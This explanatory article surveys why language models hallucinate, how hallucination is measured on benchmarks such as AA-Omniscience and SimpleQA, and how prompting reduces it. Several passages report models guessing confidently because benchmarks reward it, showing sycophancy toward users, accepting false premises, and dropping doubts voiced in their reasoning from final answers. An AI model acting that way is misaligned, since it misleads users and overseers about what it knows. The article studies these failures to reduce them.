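# Reducing Language Model Hallucination with Prompts, External Knowledge Bases and Feedback Training

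## What hallucination is and where each remedy acts

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models. Their text is nearly always fluent, but some of it is false. A hallucination is a plausible statement, presented as fact, that is untrue or unsupported by the source the model was given. Developers have three main ways to reduce hallucinations: changing the model's instructions (prompting), giving it documents to answer from (retrieval), and training it further on people's ratings of its answers (feedback training).

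The first example of hallucination is a false fact. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. The intended answer was the Production Guild of Great Britain, but ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

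Other hallucinations contradict a supplied document or add details it doesn't contain. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), describes a model that is given a passage stating that Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa and reports that the painting dates from the 17th century, although Leonardo died in 1519. In a subtler example, a model correctly answers a question about *Pride and Prejudice*'s author but adds that the manuscript was completed in 1797, which the source doesn't mention. The date may be right, but including it is still an error when every sentence must come from the supplied document.

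The examples differ in where the information should have come from. Model memory is what a model has stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Context is all the text available to the model when it answers, including instructions, the conversation so far and documents. The PGGB answers are failures of memory, while the Mona Lisa answer is a failure to use the context. In either case the model could have declined to answer or written "I don't know", which is called abstention.

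Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, use the usual example of a weather forecaster, where it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of rain. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measure a chatbot's confidence by asking the same question 50 times, grouping the answers by meaning and taking the share of the largest group. If the model is calibrated, the most common answer is right for 70% of the questions where that share is 70%. Calibration is different from truthfulness. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has no calibration error.

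### From pretraining to deployment

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. None of that text is labelled true or false. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, typically with example dialogues followed by feedback training. Developers test the candidate models, choose one and deploy it. After that, the weights normally stay fixed, while the context varies from one answer to the next.

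Prompting acts on the request, at the far end of this path. A user or developer rewrites the instructions, or splits the job into several requests (draft an answer, then check it), without changing the model's weights. This adds no knowledge beyond what the writer types in. It can change how the model uses the knowledge it has, for instance by asking it to abstain when unsure, but the model may not comply. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier preprint of the same work, describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

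Retrieval, usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), also acts at deployment, but it changes the information available to the model. Software searches an external collection, such as a company's manuals or the web, and places the passages it finds in the context before the model answers. The model can then state facts that are not in its memory, and a reader can check whether a claim is grounded, meaning supported by the source that the answer cites or that the model received. If the search finds nothing useful, the model must again either guess or abstain.

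Feedback training acts before release and changes the model's weights. People compare or rate answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict the ratings and use its scores to adjust the main model. The effect lasts through every later conversation without extra text in the context. Kalai and colleagues credit post-training with reducing conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But ratings measure approval, and *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, warns that this training also induces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy.

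Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, sort causes and remedies by data, training and inference (the moment of answering), and note that faults from different stages can compound. A gap in the training text does little harm if the model abstains when asked about what is missing. We therefore need to explain both why pretraining leaves a model disposed to produce falsehoods and why later training does not teach it to abstain.

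### Why pretraining produces false statements

Language models sometimes repeat falsehoods from their training text, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model would err even if every sentence in that text were true. Their argument compares writing true statements with the seemingly easier task of telling true statements from false ones.

Take all the plausible statements in some domain and divide them into a set of valid ones, V, and a set of errors, E. Now set a test. Half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The task is to label each item valid or invalid. Any language model can sit this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement it might generate: count a statement as "valid" if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. In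 words, the result is that the rate at which the model generates errors is at least roughly twice the rate at which it mislabels items on the test. In symbols:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that a generated statement is an error, err_iiv is the mislabelling rate ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. The calibration gap δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

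The factor of two comes from the two ways a model can fail the test. In the first, a false statement gets a probability above the threshold. That statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, at least twice as much. In the second, true statements fall below the threshold. The test counts them at half their real frequency, but a calibrated model gives everything below the threshold a total probability about equal to the true statements' full frequency. Nearly all of that probability goes to false statements, because few true statements fall below the threshold and each gets at most 1/|E|.

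The bound is informative only under certain assumptions. The training distribution is assumed to contain no errors, which favours the model, since one would expect errors in real text to lead to more errors in its output. Valid statements must be far outnumbered by plausible errors, otherwise the |V|/|E| term makes the bound too weak to be useful. This happens with true-or-false questions, and the paper has a separate theorem for multiple choice. Finally, δ must be small, which pretraining tends to ensure. If a model gave systematically too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, and an optimiser should find such an easy improvement.

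The floor is higher when the test is harder. Spelling follows patterns, so models pass the test and rarely misspell. Some facts have no pattern at all. Other tasks have a pattern that the particular model represents badly. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, probably in part because models read text in multi-letter chunks. A database of documents would not obviously help with this kind of error.

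Birthdays are the standard example. A person's name does not predict their birthday, so a model can learn the date only if it appears in the training data. Kalai and colleagues show that in this setting, a pretrained model's error rate is at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

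The share of facts seen only once in the training data can be used to estimate how often facts missing from it will come up, using an old estimator due to Alan Turing. A birdwatcher who has logged 100 sightings, 20 of them of species seen only once, should expect roughly one in five further sightings to be of a new species. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday facts appear only once, about 20% of the birthdays that come up will belong to people missing from the training data. For those people, a calibrated base model produces a date about as often as the training text would, but only one of the 365 possible dates is correct.

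The 20% is rounded. The full theorem holds with a probability of at least 99% and subtracts three terms from the one-off share: 2/364 (about half a percentage point) for lucky guesses, the calibration gap δ, and a sampling term, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. If δ is zero, the floor is about 19% with ten billion training examples and about 8% with one million. The theorem also assumes that each fact has a single correct wording and that training examples look like the questions users later ask. Kalai and colleagues concede that the second assumption is unrealistic, but argue that violating it should raise the error rate.

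Miao and Kearns tested the relationship in models small enough to control. They trained simple word-pair models on 10,000 film facts at a time and varied how many of the facts appeared only once. Hallucination rose roughly in a straight line, from near 0% when no facts appeared only once to about 50% when all did. A perfectly calibrated model would show twice that slope, but miscalibration rose as well, so the result fits the theory. They then deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating a small part of the training data, which cut hallucination by about 40% in T5-Small, a small transformer. The timing of the repetition mattered. Late in training, it helped the T5 models but made two GPT-2 models worse. All these models are tiny by current standards, so the experiments are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in a commercial chatbot.

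### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

None of this makes hallucination inevitable. The bound applies to pretrained models. A model that never errs must have a large δ, meaning it no longer matches the distribution of its training text, and later training can produce that mismatch. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that does not hallucinate. It uses a database of questions and answers plus a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language account of the preprint, also rejects the claim that hallucination is inevitable, because models can abstain.

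Abstaining reduces coverage. A system that abstains on every input never hallucinates, as *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) observes, but it is useless. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, find that giving up calibration would not be enough by itself to prevent hallucination. In their setting, a model that gives non-negligible probability to statements outside its training data will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. However, they assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is about right for birthdays but wrong for arithmetic, where a model can work out a sum it has never seen.

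Later training often makes a model more confident, although it could in principle teach the model not to answer questions about birthdays it has not learned. Across more than 650 experiments, Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, but that models were often miscalibrated after later training, typically towards overconfidence. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the version trained on people's preferences between answers was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and a version trained only on example dialogues were better calibrated.

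Kalai and colleagues blame much of hallucination on how developers score models. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores higher than abstaining whenever *p* is above zero. Even a randomly guessed birthday, which is right one time in 365, scores higher on average than "I don't know". They reviewed ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, might give some, but its rubric could still score "I don't know" below a fair answer containing hallucinations.

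Scoring by accuracy alone can favor a model that gives more false answers. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was right on 20.6%, wrong on 76.8% and abstained on 2.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0%, wrong on 20.8% and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini therefore ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many false answers. If each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, GPT-5-mini ranks higher, with about −5 per 100 questions against −56 for o4-mini. A model that abstained on every question would score zero, which is higher than both. Kalai and colleagues propose stating such penalties in the question itself, so that a model can adjust its guessing to them.

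The mathematics is nearly trivial and hard to dispute. The claim that leaderboards shape what developers build is weaker. It is plausible, since companies advertise these scores and use them to choose between versions, and three of the four authors did the work at OpenAI. But the paper does not measure how much hallucination would disappear if the scoring changed.

There is separate evidence that models often guess despite some internal sign that they should not. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, including some about a passage that lacked the answer. Just before each model's first word, they measured the margin between its strongest leaning towards an answer and its strongest leaning towards an abstention. This margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions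 well above chance in every model, but the models still leaned towards answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. A small add-on, trained on the activity of the components behind the choice to answer or abstain, made that choice correctly 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own margin did.

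## Measuring false answers and finding their causes

Before choosing a remedy, a developer needs to know how often the present system is wrong and what kinds of errors it makes. Without this baseline, nobody can tell whether a new prompt or search tool helped. To measure it, the developer collects a few hundred questions like those users ask, finds the correct answers in an authoritative source, keeps the model version and instructions constant, and grades every answer the model gives. Some questions should have no answer in the available documents, and some should contain a false assumption, because a system can do well on ordinary questions and badly on these. It also helps to save the full context behind each answer, because it is hard to work out why the model went wrong without knowing which documents it received.

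Grading answers only as right or wrong hides the difference between a false answer and an abstention. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, uses four grades. In the paper's example, the model must give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it lacks the requested precision, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain, the question counts as not attempted.

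The benchmark tests what models can recall without documents or tools. Software writes the questions from authoritative publications on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and removes ambiguous ones. The models are told to answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong, so the results show how much they still guess when asked not to. A system that searches for documents needs to be tested with its search included, as in some runs of HalluHard, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations.

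### Accuracy, hallucination rate and net score

Jackson and colleagues compute three scores from the four grades:

accuracy = correct / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The hallucination rate is the share of false answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly, not among all questions. The net score runs from −100 to 100 and is zero when a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones.

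As of December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* on both accuracy, at 79%, and net score, at 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so about 12% of its responses must be wrong and the other 9% partially correct or unanswered. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't right, is then 12 / (12 + 9), or about 57%. These last three figures are derived from the published accuracy and net score, which are rounded, so the true hallucination rate could be from about 51% to 63%.

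The model with the most knowledge answers about four-fifths of the questions correctly, but it gives a false answer to more than half of the rest. The questions are meant to be ones that only an expert could answer, so its error rate on everyday questions may be very different.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026). Its accuracy is therefore at least 45%. Its net score is at most 64, because the three highest net scores all belong to settings of Fable 5.2 and the third is 64. With so few wrong answers, a net score of 64 corresponds to an accuracy of about 66%, so Carbon's accuracy can't be much higher than that. The table compares these figures with those of two models from the benchmark's first version, in 2025, and marks derived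 numbers with ≈.

| Model | Version | Correct | Wrong | Partial or unanswered | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | 79% | ≈12% | ≈9% | ≈57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | ≈45–66% | ≈1–2% | ≈33–53% | 4% | ≈43–64 |
| GPT-5 (high) | v1 | 39% | ≈49% | ≈12% | 81% | ≈−10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | v1 | 16% | ≈22% | ≈62% | 26% | ≈−6 |

Which of the two current models is better depends on how much harm a false answer does. Fable 5.2 has the higher net score, which treats a wrong answer as exactly as bad as a right answer is good. Carbon does better if wrong answers are weighted heavily enough. The threshold is between about 1.2 and 3.5 times the value of a right answer, depending on where Carbon's accuracy falls in its range. The harm from a wrong answer could easily be above that in medicine or law, and might be below it in a quiz app.

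A low hallucination rate alone is weak evidence that a model is useful. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards at 1.7 billion parameters, has a rate of 8%, lower than any model listed except two from Google. A small model can get such a rate by abstaining on nearly every question. At 8%, it would need an accuracy of only about 7.4% to give as many right answers as wrong ones, and below that its net score would be negative. In 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lowest hallucination rates in the test but gave more wrong answers than right ones because it knew so few of the facts.

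The net score has a similar weakness, since a model that always abstains scores zero, which would have placed fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. Reporting accuracy, the share of wrong answers and the share of abstentions together addresses this, because they can move in different directions after an upgrade. The news site The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 gained 7 points on the benchmark over Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain.

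When the benchmark came out, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly, and the best net score was 4.8. Artificial Analysis has since cut the set from 6,000 questions to 3,000, removed questions that had become too easy and changed the grading model, so the old and new scores are not directly comparable. But most models score lower on the new version, so easier questions can't explain the rise from 4.8 to 67.

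The entry for Fable 5.2 also describes a product more than a single model. The word "fallback" in its label means that a safety filter can pass some questions to another model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the earlier Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions in its place. This is a reason to test the configuration that users will get.

### Checking long answers claim by claim

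A single grade is enough when the answer is a date or a name. A page of text may contain forty claims, most of them true. If one error made the whole page wrong, nearly every long answer would get the same grade, so evaluators usually split the answer into short statements and check each one.

FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, scored biographies by the share of their facts that Wikipedia supported. A language model broke each biography into single facts, and a checker compared them with Wikipedia. For example, the sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes in physics" contains four claims: her birthplace, her birth year, the number of prizes, and the field of both. The first three are true, but the fourth is false because her second prize was in chemistry, so the sentence scores 75%.

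SAFE, from Google DeepMind and collaborators in 2024, checked claims against Google search results instead of Wikipedia, so it could cover many more subjects. It first rewrote each claim to make sense on its own, for instance by replacing "she" with a name. A language model then issued several searches and decided whether the results supported the claim. SAFE's verdicts matched those of human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76.

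The share of supported claims doesn't account for omissions. A summary of a drug leaflet could list every dose correctly, leave out a dangerous interaction and still score 100%. This matters when comparing remedies because some make answers shorter or vaguer, which gives the model fewer chances to be wrong. The metric published with SAFE partly addresses this by also comparing the number of supported facts with a target, which penalises very short answers. However, it gives trivial and vital facts equal weight.

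A checklist of required content guards better against omissions. In a 2026 benchmark of legal work, built with the legal AI company Harvey, Artificial Analysis grades each document against 44 to 90 criteria and separately checks it for hallucinations. One model lists statements that contradict the case documents, quote something that isn't in them, or have no basis in them. A second model reviews each listed statement and confirms or dismisses the finding. A task with even one serious hallucination scores zero, however many criteria the document meets. The hallucination check doesn't cover citations to case law or statutes, so it could miss an invented precedent.

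### Errors in the measurement itself

Most of these checks rely on a language model as the judge, which makes mistakes of its own. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six automatic methods for detecting hallucinations on 600 answers from four small models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. It scored each method by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The best method, asking the model to evaluate its own answer, reached only 0.688. Sampling five answers and measuring their agreement reached 0.638. Three of the six methods, including a language model acting as judge, scored correct answers as more suspicious than hallucinated ones.

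Those results show that a detector can point in the wrong direction, which a developer would discover only by comparing its verdicts with those of people. They come from small models and a small set of questions, so they don't show how well a current frontier model would judge. Judging is easier with a reference answer to compare against, as in AA-Omniscience. For the original benchmark, Jackson and colleagues tried several grading models and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with human grading better than the others, including GPT-5.

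Even a fairly good judge can distort a low error rate. Suppose a judge misses 20% of false answers and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. If 10% of the answers are really false, it correctly flags 8% of the total and adds 4.5% in false alarms, for a reported rate of 12.5%. More than a third of the flagged answers are fine. If people grade a random sample, the developer can estimate both error rates and correct the result:

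true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.125 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.05) = 10%. The sample needs repeating after each remedy, since a change in answer style may also change the judge's errors.

Sampling error remains even if every grade is right. For a test of *n* questions with a share *p* wrong, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 500 questions and 10% wrong, the margin is about 2.6 percentage points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anything from 7.4% to 12.6%. A drop from 10% to 9% after a change of prompt could easily be due to chance. Narrowing the margin to one point would take nearly 3,500 questions.

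Asking the old and new systems the same questions makes the comparison more precise. The developer can ignore the questions on which both do equally well and count only those that changed. If a remedy corrects 30 answers out of 500 and spoils 10, the error rate falls by 4 points, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. The 10 spoiled answers are also worth reading, because the overall figure doesn't show them.

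The hallucination rate has a wider margin of error than accuracy because it uses only the questions that a model did not answer correctly, so it becomes less precise as models improve. In a sample of 500 questions, a model like Fable 5.2 would not answer about 105 correctly, and the margin of error on its 57% hallucination rate would be about 9.5 points.

### Five causes and how to tell them apart

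An error rate doesn't say which remedy to try. Suppose a manufacturer's support assistant tells a customer that a pump has a five-year warranty, when the correct term is three years. The same false sentence could have five causes:

- The fact is absent from model memory, perhaps because the manual never appeared in the training data.
- The model is unsure and guesses a plausible number instead of abstaining.
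- The manual is in the context, but the model misreads it and takes the figure for a different pump.
- The customer wrote "since the warranty lasts five years", and the model accepted the false premise.
- The source is wrong or stale. The assistant correctly repeats last year's manual, but the company has since changed the terms.

To separate them, the developer changes one thing at a time and asks again.

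| Suspected cause | Rerun | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact absent from memory | Put the correct passage in the context | The answer becomes right |
| Guessing when unsure | Permit "I don't know" and ask many times without the passage | The model abstains, or its answers vary |
| Source misread | Ask again with only the correct passage | The answer still contradicts the passage |
| False premise accepted | Delete the user's opinion and ask neutrally | The answer becomes right |
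| Source wrong or stale | Check the source against an authoritative one, then substitute the corrected text | The answer matched the old text and now matches the new |

It makes sense to inspect the source first. If the manual is out of date, supplying the relevant passage would only reproduce the error, and every later test would use the wrong answer as its standard. Rerunning the model alone can't reveal this problem, because the model is accurately reproducing what the manual says.

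The first two causes often occur together, when the model lacks a fact and guesses anyway. Supplying the fact can raise accuracy by turning a wrong answer into a right one, while getting the model to abstain removes the wrong answer without changing accuracy. The company would prefer to supply the fact about the pump, but abstention is the best available result for a question that no document covers.

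Repeated sampling gives more information than a single retry. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai in three attempts, the variation was a strong sign that it was guessing. If a model gives the same wrong date twenty times, it has more likely learned a falsehood, and telling it that it may abstain will probably not help much. If half the samples contain the right answer, the model has stored the fact but doesn't produce it reliably.

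Google DeepMind used this design in Humanity's First Exam, a test of easy arithmetic, reading and logic questions that it released in November 2026. Each model answers each question repeatedly. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that the top twelve models got between 99.3% and 100% of the questions right at least once. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, got only a little over 92% right every time. Nearly all the failures were therefore on questions the models could answer. The error rate per answer may be much lower than 8%, since a single wrong answer fails the question.

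This variation can also mislead a developer who reruns only the failures. Suppose the assistant gives the wrong warranty 40% of the time. After a wrong answer, asking again will produce the right one 60% of the time, even if nothing has changed. A developer who deleted the customer's opinion before the second attempt might blame sycophancy when the answer changed only by chance. The developer can guard against this by rerunning the original request as many times as the altered one and comparing how often each goes wrong.

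More than one change will correct some false answers. For example, the assistant may give the right warranty either when the customer's opinion is removed or when the manual is added. In that case, the model had probably learned the fact, but its answer followed the customer's opinion when no document contradicted it. Testing the two changes separately and then together shows whether either is enough.

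Once the causes are sorted, the developer can estimate the most that each remedy could achieve. Suppose 50 of 500 answers are wrong, and 30 of those become reliably right when the correct passage is supplied. Retrieval could then cut the error rate from 10% to 4% at best, if the search always found the right passage and caused no new errors. The estimate is rough because the share of errors corrected, 30 out of 50, has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. But if the passage had corrected only 5 of the 50, even a perfect search system would have left the error rate at 9%.

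## Prompts that discourage guessing and check answers

Prompting is usually the first remedy to try, because a developer can change an instruction in minutes and test it the same day. A prompt can get the model to abstain instead of guessing, or to check an answer before the customer sees it. But if the support assistant never learned the length of the pump's warranty, no wording will produce the right answer except by luck. The techniques that need the least computation add one sentence to the instructions, while those that need the most call the model several times for each question.

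### Permission to abstain

The simplest change is to tell the model that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models recognise when they should abstain, using 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out essential information. For example, a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at the prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A model got credit for declining to answer, expressing uncertainty or pointing out what was missing.

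Without special instructions, how well the models abstained ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Model size made almost no difference. The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 abstained about as well as the 8-billion-parameter version.

Kirichenko and colleagues then added a system prompt (instructions that the developer places before the conversation) that described when the model should abstain. Models abstained on more of the unanswerable questions, and the share of abstentions that were appropriate did not fall significantly, so the models were not just refusing everything. The researchers still doubt that a prompt can fix the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty. Their automatic judge matched human labels on only 88% of a sample, so small differences between models may not mean much.

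Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, but permission to abstain is still not enough for some current ones. All models tested on the AA-Omniscience benchmark get the same permission, yet Claude Fable 5.2's hallucination rate is more than ten times Gemini 4 Carbon's. A developer who switches models can't assume that the old wording will still work.

A warning can also target one kind of error, such as accepting a false premise. In *Multi-model assurance analysis*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 simulated patient cases, which physicians validated. Each case contained one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it elaborated on the invented detail. They collected 5,400 answers from six models, testing each with default settings, with a prompt designed to reduce hallucinations, and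 with the temperature set to zero.

The warning in the prompt lowered the average hallucination rate from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o did best, but even with the warning it elaborated on 23% of the invented details, down from 53%. These rates are high partly because every case contained an invented detail, so they don't estimate how often the models would err on ordinary cases.

Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token, and setting it to zero gave no significant improvement. This is expected because at zero the model always picks the most probable next token, which doesn't help if the most probable continuation treats the invented disease as real.

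The phrasing of a false claim also affects whether models accept it. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation, but they can learn* reports that Omar and others tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts containing health misinformation in a larger study published in 2026. *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation* reports that presenting the claim with a logical fallacy usually made models less likely to accept it, but an appeal to authority made them more likely to. A warning that works when a user states a falsehood plainly may fail when the user attributes it to a senior doctor, so the test set should include both.

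Developers can build such tests for their own field by asking about things that don't exist, since any details the model gives about them must be unsupported. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, did this in 45 of 100 questions about orthodontics. They also sorted the errors by severity, because a made-up treatment protocol could do more harm than a made-up citation. *AdversaRiskQA* (2026) provides questions with planted misinformation in health, finance and law.

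### Stating the cost of an error

Permission to abstain leaves open how sure the model should be before it answers. A stated penalty settles this. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the chance of being right is *p*, the average score for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero, meaning that p is greater than L − pL. Moving pL to the left gives p(1 + L) > L, so the model should answer only if

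p > L / (1 + L)

| Cost of an error (L) | Answer only if the chance of being right is above | Average score for answering when that chance is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 |

The right value of L depends on the application. If a correct answer about the pump saves the company a $5 support call and a wrong one leads to a $45 refund, an error costs nine times what a right answer is worth. An assistant that is 80% sure of the warranty should abstain. If the refund were only $15, the assistant should answer.

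The developer can also state the rule as partial credit for abstaining. With L = 3, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0.75 and an error 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3 again, so the best decision is the same under both versions. Kalai and colleagues used the partial-credit version because they consider it easier to understand.

In February 2026 they tried it on four models that were then at or near the frontier: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first with no mention of scoring and then with a sentence or two stating the scoring rule added to each question, for penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. At a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised the net score by 3 points for Gemini, 7 for Claude, 13 for GPT-5 and 20 for Grok.

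The models adjusted in the right direction but not far enough. In all cases but one, they abstained more as the threshold rose. Yet at penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. A score is negative exactly when the share of attempted questions answered correctly is below the threshold. At the penalty of 9, the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 90% confidence, but fewer than 90% of each model's answers were right.

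The threshold is only useful if the model's confidence is accurate. Suppose a model is 90% confident on a group of questions but right on only 70% of them. With L = 3 it will answer, because 90% is above the 75% threshold, and it will lose 0.2 points per question on average. A developer might partly compensate by stating a higher penalty than the real one. They can check whether this helps by trying several stated penalties on the test questions and scoring every run with the real penalty.

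An instruction can also increase guessing. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that errors would not be penalized and asked for its best guess, its abstentions on SimpleQA fell from 63.2% to 1.5% and its false answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Right answers rose only from 16.0% to 21.8%, so fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right, and most of the earlier abstentions had avoided a false answer. An instruction such as "always give the customer an answer", which a company might add to make its assistant seem more helpful, could have a similar effect.

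### Reasoning before answering

Asking a model to work through a problem before it answers takes one request, but the longer response costs more. The reasoning helps when the answer follows from what the model knows or has in its context, as in arithmetic or a comparison of two dates. It doesn't help the model work out a fact it never learned, such as a person's birthday.

Developers now train many models to reason at length without being asked. This training can make the models worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were made from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B respectively. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average when they should have, although their accuracy on answerable questions improved.

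The decline also appeared in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training concentrates on. The researchers made unanswerable problems in these subjects by taking ordinary ones and deleting everything before the final question. The reasoning models often invented the missing information and then solved the resulting problem. As the limit on s1.1's reasoning rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on reasoning questions rose, but its abstention stayed about the same or got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed, so this may not hold for every reasoning model.

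In many cases the models expressed doubts in their reasoning but left them out of the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have some internal representation of whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain when it isn't. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training rewards definite answers too strongly.

Software that searches the reasoning for signs of doubt and turns those answers into abstentions may withhold answers that the model should have given. When Kirichenko and colleagues let their judge read the reasoning as well as the answer, it found more expressions of uncertainty, but more of the resulting "abstentions" were on questions that the model should have answered. The problem was worst for models like s1.1, whose training encourages them to write "Wait" and criticise their own work even when they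 are on the right track. The system prompt that described when to abstain was a simpler fix, and it helped reasoning models as well as ordinary ones.

### Drafting, then verifying

A model can also check its own draft. The best-known procedure is Chain-of-Verification, which Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues at Meta introduced in 2023. It has four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer. Asked for politicians born in New York, it might list Hillary Clinton.
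2. The model reads the draft and writes questions that would test it, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. The model answers those questions without the draft in its context. Here the answer should be Chicago.
4. The model compares the new answers with the draft and writes a corrected version, without Clinton.

The separation in the third step is important because the model tends to repeat what the draft contains if the draft is still in the context. The procedure also relies on models being better at narrow questions than at broad ones. When Dhuliawala and colleagues asked Llama 65B for lists like this one, only about 17% of the names were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly.

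On those lists, Chain-of-Verification cut the average number of wrong names per answer from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. In biographies, the FActScore, or share of supported facts, rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Most of what the procedure removed was false, but it also removed some true details. Llama 65B is far weaker than current models, so these figures are a poor guide to how much the procedure would help them.

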